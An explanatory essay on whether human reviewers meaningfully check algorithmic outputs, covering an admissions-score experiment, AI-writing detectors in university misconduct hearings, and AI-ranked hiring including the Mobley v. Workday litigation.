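A patient who thinks an insurer ended her care too early can cite Medicare's criteria and her medical notes, but an applicant rejected by a selective university has no comparable standard to appeal to. The university is choosing a whole class, so admitting one cellist can lower another's chances, and two sensible officers could choose differently without either making a mistake. Researchers therefore can't count how many errors the officers correct, but they can test whether decisions depend on something that shouldn't matter. Lee and colleagues did this in a randomised experiment at a highly selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle.

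### How the university came to use a score

The university used to sort applications into three pools by SAT and ACT scores and read the top pool first. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it stopped requiring the tests and received more applications. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, describe a possible substitute, a model that predicts whether the university will admit an applicant. When they tried it on 2,650 past applications, its top pool contained 91.9% of the people the university had admitted, compared with 82.5% for a test-score pool of the same size.

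The model is trained to predict the university's own past decisions. If officers used to undervalue applicants from rural schools, the model would learn to do the same, and its predictions would look more accurate because they would match those decisions.

Officers see a number from 1 to 10 instead of the predicted probability of admission, with 10 given to the tenth of applicants whose predicted chances are highest. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims recommend this kind of display because, as with the parole tool described earlier, a predicted chance describes a group and doesn't show which of its members will get in. An applicant with a 10 isn't necessarily stronger than one with a 9, especially as the model had no access to recommendation letters.

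### Two models, two scores for one applicant

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models are about equally accurate but make different predictions about the same person. Suppose two models are each right about 90 of 100 applicants, but each is wrong about a different 10. They disagree about 20 applicants, and their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one model's prediction for any of the 20. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) calls this arbitrariness highly problematic when the decision has serious consequences for the person.

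Lee and colleagues built two models using the same method and kinds of information, including grades, courses, essays, activities and demographic details. They trained Model 1 on applications from 2020–21 and Model 2 on those plus the previous year's. On the ranking measure described earlier for Epic's sepsis model, the two scored 0.87 and 0.88 on one set of past applications. Yet they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. About one applicant in five received scores at least three steps apart, such as a 4 from one model and a 7 from the other.

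The problem grows when researchers compare more than two models. Lee, Harvey and colleagues, in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, trained 1,000 versions of a similar model on random resamples of the same university's data. They measured each applicant's self-consistency, which is the chance that two randomly chosen versions agree on whether the applicant belongs in the top fifth. If M₁ of the M versions put the applicant there and M₀ do not, then:

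self-consistency = 1 − 2M₀M₁ / (M(M − 1))

The researchers counted a result as consistent if it scored at least 0.95, which is about the score of an applicant whom 975 of the 1,000 versions put in the top fifth. They found that 9% of applicants were consistently in the top fifth and 60% were consistently outside it. For the other 31%, the result depended on which version the university used. Since the top fifth holds 20% of applicants, more than half of its places in any one version went to people whom other versions might have left out. When the researchers removed race from the data, as a 2023 Supreme Court ruling requires, the share of applicants whose result depended on the version rose to 42%.

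Multiplicity isn't always this severe. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that many different models can make largely the same predictions, so an institution has to measure how much its own models disagree.

### A coin flip between two honest scores

To test whether scores sway officers, Lee and colleagues calculated both models' scores for every applicant and chose at random which one the officers saw. The officers did not know which model a score came from. A more direct test would inflate some applicants' scores and deflate others', but that would be unethical because it would knowingly give officers misleading information about real people.

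No applicant received a score from a model known to be worse. Model 2 had done slightly better on past data, but its older records might have made it less suitable for the new applicants. The university had already decided that it needed a scoring tool, so without the experiment it would probably have picked one model for everybody, and that choice would have been just as arbitrary for the individual. This seems a good but incomplete defence, since the researchers themselves accept that the design had a real consequence for applicants whose lower score was shown.

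Choosing the model at random also helps separate the effect of the score from the strength of the applicant. The university admitted high-scoring applicants more often under both models, but that doesn't show that the scores influenced officers, since strong applicants tend to have both high scores and impressive files. Where the models disagreed, it was random whether officers saw the higher or the lower score, so applicants shown with their higher score and those shown with their lower score were otherwise alike on average.

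Lee and colleagues call the quantity they wanted algorithmic sensitivity. It is the average change in the chance of a favourable decision when the decision-maker sees a more favourable prediction about the same person. For an applicant with two different scores, let H be the higher and L the lower. Y(H) is 1 if the university would admit the applicant after officers saw H, and 0 if it would not. Y(L) is the same for L. Then:

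algorithmic sensitivity = average of Y(H) − Y(L)

Nobody can observe both outcomes for one applicant, but the difference between the two groups' admission rates estimates the average effect. Calculating it doesn't require knowing which applicants deserved a place.

| Applicants on whom the models disagreed | Number | Admission rate, higher score shown | Admission rate, lower score shown | Difference in percentage points (standard error) |
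|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 (0.48) |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 (0.46) |
| All | 14,305 | about 4.4% | about 4.0% | 0.42 (0.33) |

### How much influence the result leaves open

The 95% confidence interval, about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The data are compatible with no influence, but not with a large one.

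But a difference of 1.1 percentage points would raise an applicant's chance of a place by more than a quarter, because the university admits only 4% of the people concerned. Across 14,305 applicants, the displayed score would have determined the outcome for at least 150 people, in a year when the university admitted about 1,060. Lee and colleagues say that they found little evidence that decisions were sensitive to the displayed score, but did not establish that decisions were exactly the same whichever score officers saw.

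An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If a high score impressed one officer and made another suspicious, the average effect could be zero even though individual results still depended on the coin flip.

The breakdown by size of disagreement is another reason for caution. The researchers found no consistent pattern in it, but in the half of the table where Model 1 gave the higher score, the printed effects have the opposite sign to the differences between the admission rates beside them. Recalculating from those rates, assuming the coin flip split each group evenly, gives a slightly different result. Showing the higher score didn't help applicants whose scores were one step apart, but when the scores were two to six steps apart, the university admitted about 4.2% of applicants if officers saw the higher score and 3.1% if they saw the lower one. That difference has a standard error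 of about 0.4 points, so chance alone would rarely produce it in a single planned comparison.

This was not a planned comparison, and the pattern is erratic. A higher score seems to have helped at three steps and hurt at five, which is hard to explain as anything but noise. So the recalculation doesn't overturn the main result, but another experiment should look specifically at large disagreements.

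Two of the researchers' own checks are too imprecise to be very reassuring. Among 3,561 applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, the average effect was about half a percentage point in size. The researchers treat it as null, but a sample that small could easily miss an effect of one or two points. Among 1,740 applicants from under-represented minorities, the estimate was 1.6 points with a standard error of 1.2, which is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a gain of four points.

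### Why the officers may have been hard to sway

The working conditions favoured independent judgement. The officers were experienced professionals who had the essays, recommendation letters and background information in each file. The university described the score as a rough guide to where to focus and set no cut-off, so a low score could not eliminate anyone automatically. Any of these conditions might explain the result, but the experiment didn't vary them, so it can't show which mattered.

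It also can't show how officers treated the score. They may have ignored it, or they may have relied on it while treating a 6 and a 7 as much the same. The difference matters if the university later buys a model with a worse fault, because officers who discount only small differences might follow a badly wrong score, while those who ignore scores would be unaffected.

Lee and colleagues say they did not show that officers perform the oversight that defenders of human review assume. They also did not show that the models were fair or suitable for admissions. The design could not have revealed a fault that both models shared. If both gave a 3 to a talented student because her school offered few advanced courses, the officers would have seen a 3 whichever model was used. Because the officers saw a score for every applicant, the experiment also doesn't show whether they would have chosen a different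 class without scores.

Other universities use AI in ways that officers may find harder to discount. Syracuse has generative AI review transcripts first and attach a short summary to each application, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*. The university says its staff make every decision, but an officer who relies on a summary may never learn what it left out, whereas an officer given a score can set it aside and read the file.

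Virginia Tech uses the software as a check on a person. One employee and one AI model each score an essay on a 12-point scale, and a second employee reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points, according to the university's *FAQs* (2025). Previously, two people scored every essay, and a third read it only if their scores differed by more than four points. The new rule can't help an applicant whose essay the employee and the model both underrate.

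### Advisers who knew more than the software

A reviewer who isn't swayed by a score may still contribute nothing useful. A trial at Georgia State University offers some evidence that people can add information an algorithm lacks. In 2016 the university randomly assigned about half of 1,037 new students to specially trained advisers, who used software that flagged students at risk of dropping out. After six years, the graduation rate was 7% higher among the students assigned to these advisers.

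Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, paired students who looked nearly identical in the university's records at enrolment, then randomly swapped the advisers' recorded actions within each pair. If the advisers' choices contained no information beyond those records and had no effect on students, the swaps should not have weakened the connection between actions and later results. The swaps weakened it for five of the 20 kinds of action. Those five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions, which is the basis for the estimate that about two-thirds were plausibly aimed at particular students using context the algorithm lacked.

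The advisers' notes make this believable. One adviser planned a student's timetable so that the classrooms were close together, because the student had a health condition. Another let a struggling student drop a mathematics course because the student had a workable plan to take it in the summer. A different student also wanted a break from mathematics but was short of credits, so the adviser pressed them to enrol.

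The two-thirds figure is still closer to an upper estimate than to a count of expert decisions. It includes every action of a kind that passed the test, and Schechtman and colleagues prove that such data alone cannot establish expertise. For instance, students who ask for help with next term's timetable probably already intend to come back. The researchers also had no access to the software's risk scores and used only records from enrolment. An adviser who reacted to a bad grade in the second year could therefore seem to know something the software didn't, even if the software also had the grade.

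The trial compared the whole programme with ordinary advising, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the advisers' judgement. Having more time for each student probably mattered, since each adviser in the programme had about 150 students, compared with about 300 under the university's normal arrangements and 700 before it hired more staff. Of the eleven institutions in the wider trial, only Georgia State had significant gains. Many of the others could not keep enough advisers.

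An adviser can also ask a follow-up question, and a student who gets poor advice can return the next week. An admissions officer normally has to decide from what the applicant and the school sent in.

### A rejection without reasons

Suppose the university tells a rejected applicant that its officers read her whole file and that her score made no difference. If true, this answers the complaint that she was rejected because of which year's data someone used to train the model, but it doesn't tell her why she was rejected. Decisions that don't depend on an arbitrary score can still be arbitrary for other reasons. An officer who tossed a coin over every application would have an algorithmic sensitivity of zero, and so would one who rejected everybody from a particular town.

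The university can reply that it owes her less than a court owes a defendant. Nobody has a right to a place, there are more good applicants than places, and she has probably applied elsewhere. Writing individual letters to the roughly 18,500 people it did not admit would take time that officers could spend reading applications. In many cases, officers could honestly tell an applicant only that she was as good as some of the people who got in. A lottery among qualified applicants would also give her no personal reason for her rejection, and it could still be fair.

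That reply is convincing about detailed letters, but it doesn't justify failing to tell applicants that a model scored them. A lottery is fair partly because everyone knows it is a lottery. *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some colleges are quietly adding AI to their evaluations, although the national association of admissions counsellors added a section to its ethics guide in 2025 asking for transparency about AI. An applicant who doesn't know that a model scored her can't ask what data it was trained on, or point out that the form recorded her courses wrongly.

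The university could meet its duty to give reasons with less work than writing 18,500 letters. It could publish what its officers look for and what the score is for, tell applicants that a model scored them, and let them correct factual mistakes before the decision. It could also have officers note the main reason for each rejection and share it with applicants who ask. An applicant might then learn that the orchestra already had enough cellists, and she could check that this reason had nothing to do with her score.

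## University panels that judge students flagged by AI-writing detectors

When a university finds a student guilty of having AI write her essay, it accuses her of doing something wrong, which it does not do when it rejects an applicant. The student may be the only person who knows whether the accusation is true. The panel that hears her case may have little evidence besides the essay and a percentage from a detector.

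### What the percentage means

Some AI-writing detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model and how much that predictability varies across the text. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Both kinds detect patterns in wording and have no information about how the student worked.

Turnitin, whose software many universities use, reports the percentage of a document that AI tools may have generated or modified. A score of 100% means that the software classed the whole text as AI writing, not that the student is certainly guilty. The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* puts the apparent margin of error at 15 percentage points either way, so a score of 50% could mean anything from 35% to 65%. Turnitin tells universities not to act on the percentage alone.

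The chance that a flagged student is guilty depends partly on how many students cheat. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, against the rules. A detector catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the other 900, or 2%. Of the 98 flagged students, 18 are innocent, or nearly one in five. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would flag 16 guilty students and about 20 innocent ones.

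A student who submits 40 honest essays during a degree, each with a 1% risk of a false flag, has about a one-in-three chance of being falsely flagged at least once, if the risks are independent. In practice, the errors may cluster on students whose ordinary style resembles AI writing, so that a few face repeated accusations and most face none.

### Accuracy in 2026

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag human writing. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages that people had written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19. Finding no errors in 495 passages is still compatible with a true error rate of about six in 1,000. The writers were also established bloggers, short-story writers and scientists, whose prose may differ from a student's.

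*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on writing closer to student work, using essays that applicants to an American master's programme had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of the applicants and Pangram 0.3%.

Other tools are much worse. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, also written before ChatGPT. False positive rates on the same texts ranged from 0% to 100%. None of these three studies tested Turnitin. Older results for Turnitin may no longer apply because it changed its model in October 2026.

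A detector can also correctly identify AI wording and still mislead a panel about misconduct. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model polish research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals but 64% and 38% of the polished versions, respectively. A student who writes her own essay and polishes it with software her course permits could get the same flag as one who wrote nothing. The model could reword whole sentences, so a simple grammar check is probably less likely to trigger a flag. When Karr and colleagues put AI text through a "humanizer", a program that disguises it, the detectors caught less than 4%.

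The evidence on whether detectors wrongly flag some groups more often than others is mixed. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) cites a finding that detectors misclassified over 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. That finding comes from a 2023 test on 91 essays by Chinese students, and the same detectors misclassified about 5% of essays by American schoolchildren. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech, but suggests that the result depends on the language, because learners of Czech make more of the grammatical errors that make a text look human. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) found that a detector from 2019 flagged 1.7% of posts from online forums for autistic people and 1.2% of posts from general forums. A university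 could check how its current detector treats different groups by running it on archived essays from before ChatGPT.

### From a flag to a finding

Typically a tutor sees a high score, talks to the student and sends a report to an academic integrity officer. The officer decides whether to investigate, and serious cases go to a panel of staff. Adelaide University's *Academic Misconduct Procedure* gives the officer five working days to examine the report and excludes officers with a conflict of interest. A student who loses can appeal within the university and then perhaps to an outside body, which in England and Wales is the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), an ombudsman for students. American courts mostly ask whether the university followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its decision.

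The early stages of an appeal may add little scrutiny. Mark Pieterson, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown, first had to appeal to the professor who had accused him, according to FOX 26's *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*. He lost that appeal and another to the head of department, and won only when four deans questioned the reliability of the evidence.

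Unlike a plagiarism checker, an AI detector has no copied source to show a panel, as Chambers and Kelley point out, so nobody can check a flag by looking something up. A second official who looks at the same percentage adds no evidence. Reading the essay helps only somewhat. In an experiment in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, five admissions staff working without a detector read essays by applicants and by AI. Most could tell the two kinds apart to some extent, but one gave nearly every essay the same rating.

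Panels therefore tend to expect the student to provide proof. A University of Melbourne student told the student union, UMSU, that their hearing lasted around five minutes. The only question was whether they could think of why the software might have flagged their writing, which an innocent student can hardly answer. The university dropped the allegation the following week.

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025), summarising an ABC News investigation. Students had to prove their innocence against a single AI-generated report, according to NDTV's *Australian university caught using AI to wrongly accuse students of cheating*. Dataconomy adds that officials told students to hand over their notes and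 complete internet search histories. Even a complete history could not rule out that a student had used a chatbot on someone else's phone.

The university called the figures substantially overstated and said that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. Some of the students in the other three-quarters may have been innocent but unable to prove it. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

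Delays put further pressure on students. Louisiana State University received 1,488 misconduct cases of all kinds in autumn 2025, and 693 were still open in mid-January, according to WBRZ's *Navigating AI, students flagged for misconduct wait for hearing* (2026). One student there said she had admitted using AI because an appeal would have held up the grades she needed for a scholarship (Black Enterprise's *LSU Community Is In Shambles Due To AI ‘Cheating’ Allegations*). A confession is weaker evidence if innocent students have a good reason to confess.

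Many universities decide these cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning that guilt must be more likely than not. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* argues that a detector score cannot meet that standard. In the example of 98 flagged students, it apparently could, because 82% of them are guilty. But a panel that accepted the score as sufficient proof would have to penalise all 98, so the hearings would change nothing. Real panels also seldom know how common cheating is in a course or how often the detector errs on that kind of essay, so they can't calculate a figure like 82%.

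### Orion Newby's essay

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay. Newby is autistic, and a tutor from the university's support programme had helped him. His professor gave the essay zero and reported him after Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-written.

*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the ruling in Newby's lawsuit, recounts that he denied using AI and sent the integrity officer results from two other detectors, both of which rated the essay as human writing. Thirteen days after the report, the officer told him that the professor had found him responsible and that he had to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor and the officer had apparently each relied on the other to decide, since the professor then emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, but that its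 system seemed to hold students responsible by default unless they objected again.

Newby appealed to the same officer, who denied the appeal two days later. The officer said that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and thought the professor's evidence was good enough.

In January 2026 Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She held that the professor's email had undermined his own accusation, that Adelphi had denied Newby an adviser and ignored his evidence, and that Newby's appeal was not meaningful because it went to the person who made the original decision.

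The judge in Orion Newby's lawsuit ruled on whether Adelphi had good grounds for finding that he used AI. The judge did not decide who wrote the essay, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby had not used AI. The favourable scores Newby submitted from two other detectors were not obviously better evidence than Turnitin's, but a university that relies on one detector should explain why it disregards two others.

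The formal sanction was only a workshop, but Newby's parents learned that a second offence could lead to expulsion. According to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, they spent over $100,000 on the case, an amount few families could afford.

### Drafts, questions and invented references

The OIA's *Casework note* says that the university has the burden of proving misconduct. It suggests looking at the student's notes, drafts and earlier work, and questioning the student in an oral examination, or viva. The OIA's published case summaries describe panels that used some of these methods badly.

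In one case from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a panel recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to paraphrase, but the transcript of the viva showed that the student had admitted only to looking up synonyms on Google. The panel had not considered any drafts, although the university's rules said it would ask for them. It also had not considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA told the university to reconsider the allegations but accepted a separate finding that somebody had given the student too much help.

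Another panel relied on the viva alone. It had not shown the student the evidence beforehand, and it asked about the subject but not about how the student had written the assignment. The student said too much time had passed to remember the work well. The OIA upheld the student's complaint.

The timing of a viva matters because questioning is useful only if innocent students do much better than guilty ones. The table applies invented failure rates to the 98 flagged students. It assumes that 70% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent cannot explain their essays if the panel questions them within days, and that these figures rise to 80% and 50% if it waits for months.

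| What the panel relies on | Guilty students penalised, out of 80 | Innocent students penalised, out of 18 | Share of penalties that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| Score and a viva within days | 56 | 2 | 3% |
| Score and a viva months later | 64 | 9 | 12% |

A viva held promptly spares 16 innocent students but also lets 24 guilty ones go. A student who had AI write the essay can study it before the viva, and an anxious student may do badly even if she wrote the essay herself.

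Comparing an essay with the student's earlier work gives a panel evidence independent of the detector, but the student has to see the comparison. In one complaint that the OIA upheld, a panel compared an autistic student's essay with other essays without showing the student all of them, and did not properly consider the student's planning notes. The software had also flagged an earlier essay, which the university accepted as the student's own. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

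Invented references are stronger evidence. In October 2026 Dubai's Court of Cassation upheld a master's student's dismissal, according to Gulf News' *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*. He argued that detectors were unreliable, but an expert had found that his thesis cited court rulings that did not exist. The court held that doubts about the software did not affect this evidence. A university also doesn't need to establish whether a person or a machine invented the sources before penalising a student for citing them.

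But a wrong reference may be a clerical mistake. A postgraduate in another OIA case said they had mixed up a large number of sources, and supplied the correct ones along with earlier versions of the essay. The university had not explained why it rejected this account, and agreed to reconsider the case.

Courts have also accepted academics' own judgement of the work. In February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion of a doctoral student, Haishan Yang, after faculty said his exam answers showed signs of AI (Brown, 2026, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*). Yang had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal, according to LCW's *Federal court upholds university's disciplinary process in AI misconduct case*. This procedure was far better than Newby's, but the admissions experiment suggests that a reader's sense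 of what AI writing looks like is not very dependable by itself.

### A reason to ask questions

Universities that keep detectors can defend them as a way of deciding whom to question. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* tells staff that a high score is not proof and that the detector is only one of several ways to look for inappropriate AI use. Cheating is unfair to students who do their own work, and staff cannot question every student about every essay. Even without software, tutors would suspect some students. Adelphi thought Newby's essay "too advanced" for a first-year student, according to Newsday, and nobody knows how often such hunches are wrong.

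Aformeziem wants universities to stop using detectors as primary evidence and to rely more on staged drafts and oral defences, but accepts that these take more staff time per student. Some universities have dropped Turnitin's detector anyway, including Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin in Australia in January 2026. One reason to agree with them is that students who use humanizers mostly avoid being flagged, so the students questioned are those who did not disguise their use of AI or did not use it at all.

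A hearing can justify a penalty if the panel could defend its finding to the student without mentioning the detector's score. It might point out that her essay cites cases that do not exist, or that a week after submitting it she could not explain its main argument. She must also have known what the rules allowed, seen the evidence in time to answer it, and been able to appeal to someone not involved in the first decision. If the panel has only the score, it should not penalise her, even if most students in her position are guilty. It could still ask her to do a short supervised assessment on the same subject, with no finding on her record, and mark that instead.

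## Recruiters who choose from an AI-ranked list

A student flagged by a detector at least learns of the accusation and can answer it. A job applicant whom software ranks 400th out of 1,000 usually gets a form email or no reply, and perhaps nobody read her application. Employers still say that people make their hiring decisions, which may be true of everyone they hire even if no person considered the applicants they turned down.

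### How an application reaches a recruiter

The simplest screening software applies a rule the employer chose, such as rejecting anyone unwilling to relocate. Other software grades applicants. Workday, an American company whose business software more than 11,500 organisations use, offers Candidate Skills Match. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), this feature picks out the skills in a job posting and in an application, then reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Software can also rank applicants with a language model, which turns the job description and each résumé into separate lists of numbers representing their content. The software then puts the résumés whose numbers are closest to the job description's at the top.

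The employer decides how many applications its staff read. In a 2025 court brief, Workday said its customers can open every application, and some may. Others may sort applicants into groups and reject a whole group with a mass email, or read only applications from people recommended by someone they know. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. The other 79% could include firms where a recruiter only glances at a ranked list.

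### The good applicant in 51st place

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 100 of them would do it well, and the software puts 30 of those 100 in its top 50. The top 50 then includes 20 weak applicants and leaves out 70 strong ones, which makes 90 mistakes. Even with perfect judgment, recruiters who open only those 50 files can correct just 20 of the mistakes, by rejecting the weak applicants, because they never see the 70 strong ones who were left out.

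The employer is unlikely to notice. It has one vacancy and 30 good candidates, so the recruiters will probably be pleased with the list. The people left out bear almost all of the harm.

Fair-minded recruiters can also reproduce a bias in the ranking. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants are over 40 and are just as good as the rest, but the top 50 contains 40 younger people and 10 older ones. If the recruiters ignore age and invite ten people from the list to interview, they will on average invite eight younger applicants and two older ones. To invite five of each, they would have to choose half of the older people on the list and an eighth of the younger ones. They would have no reason to do that unless they knew the ranking was biased.

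### When people can see every candidate

Recruiters might correct a biased tool if they could see all the files. Wilson and colleagues tested this with people recruited online in the United States. They analysed 1,526 screening decisions across 16 occupations, made by 528 participants.

In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people for interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Their names and club memberships indicated their race, and all were men. The researchers chose these four résumés to be about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him.

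Participants did the first round without AI and saw simulated AI recommendations in the other three, which were unbiased in one round, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the remaining one. To make the moderate bias realistic, the researchers had three language models rank résumés and copied how strongly the models favoured white candidates. Other participants saw the same degree of bias in favour of non-white candidates. Severely biased recommendations included every qualified candidate from one group and none from the other.

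Anyone who chose three of the four good candidates had to choose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often those two were white, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model. The AI figures are averages across the three racial comparisons.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs: white share of AI's choices | High-status jobs: participants chose more white candidates | Low-status jobs: white share of AI's choices | Low-status jobs: participants chose more white candidates |
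|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Even-handed | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Non-white candidates only | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They resisted slightly when it recommended only one group.

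The 90.4% figure implies that a white candidate reached the shortlist about 95% of the time and an equally good non-white candidate about 55% of the time. Without AI, both rates were about 75%. The 90.4% figure doesn't mean that participants excluded non-white candidates nine times out of ten, because a shortlist with two white candidates still had room for one of the others.

Few of the factors the researchers measured protected participants from the AI's influence. Participants with hiring experience were no more independent of the AI than those without it. Participants who called the recommendations poor still followed them to a large extent. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they were without AI.

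Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant, a severe bias that matched a common stereotype, such as favoring white candidates for well-paid jobs, moved choices by only about 4 points on average. A severe bias that went against the stereotype moved them by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may resist a bias more easily when it is obvious. They cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

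The most promising remedy was an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that many employers use in bias training. Taking it before the screening task shifted choices about 13 points away from racial stereotypes. But no single comparison behind that figure was statistically significant, and the figure combines rounds with and without AI, so it doesn't show that the test made people rely less on the software.

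The design probably made the recommendations more influential than they would be in some real hiring decisions. The four candidates were about equally good and the participant had to drop one, so the AI's recommendation was a natural tiebreaker. The experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because software recommended it. Still, an employer with hundreds of qualified applicants makes many close decisions, and a small effect on each can add up to a large disparity.

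The participants also had no career or employer at stake, unlike the admissions officers whose decisions barely changed with the score they saw. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies have had conflicting results on whether people amplify or reduce AI bias, and they call for research with experienced recruiters. Their results are good evidence that being able to choose differently is not enough to make people do so.

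### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its platform and they rejected him every time, in several cases within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). His remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it to.

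Workday's defence relies on its customers' role in hiring. In *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson told ITPro that customers keep full control of hiring and that the tools consider only job qualifications. In its 2025 brief, Workday compared its recruiting software to Microsoft Word, an off-the-shelf product that buyers use as they like. It said it stresses human decision-making but does not prescribe how customers review applications. This makes the defence weaker evidence of human review, because Workday can't assure an applicant that anyone read her file if it leaves the method to its customers.

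In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company acted as its customers' agent, because the customers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software. She distinguished this from software that only applies an employer's own criteria, which she compared to a spreadsheet. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

In May 2025 Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join the age claim. Workday had objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, because its AI can't reject an applicant without some involvement from the employer. Lin answered that Mobley's claim covered software that participates in decisions, not only software that rejects people automatically. An applicant whom Candidate Skills Match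 graded "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation.

The order also described the alleged injury as having to compete on unequal terms. Applicants who seek a change in the practice don't have to prove that they would have got the job, though they may need to show more to win damages. On this view, a recruiter's final choice doesn't undo the injury, because the applicant was already at a disadvantage when the recruiter chose.

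In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment law to continue, reasoning that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

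In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports their main statistic, that rejections of Black applicants were more than 18 standard deviations from the number expected without a disparity. Chance is therefore an implausible explanation, but the statistic gives little indication of the gap's size. If software assessed a million people from each of two groups and rejected 90% of one and 90.8% of the other, the difference would be about 19 standard deviations. That gap would still mean 8,000 additional rejections.

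The plaintiffs also argue that rejections at night and on weekends point to automation. The timing is some evidence of that, but Workday's customers can set up simple rejection rules without AI and delay the emails. An email at 2 a.m. might therefore mean that a model graded the applicant badly, that she gave a disqualifying answer about relocating, or that a recruiter rejected her the previous afternoon.

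On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse the larger groups and break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

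If the two sets of employers had similar jobs and applicants, that comparison would be evidence that the software wasn't the cause. But most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence, so a sizeable difference in rates might not show up in a few people's experiences. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools put anyone at a disadvantage.

### What California and Colorado require

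California's privacy regulations apply to a business's hiring tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The regulations, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), count a reviewer as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

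Businesses already using automated decision-making tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply with California's new rules, according to Akin Gump's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision Making Technology*. Employers will have to let applicants opt out unless they offer them an appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026).

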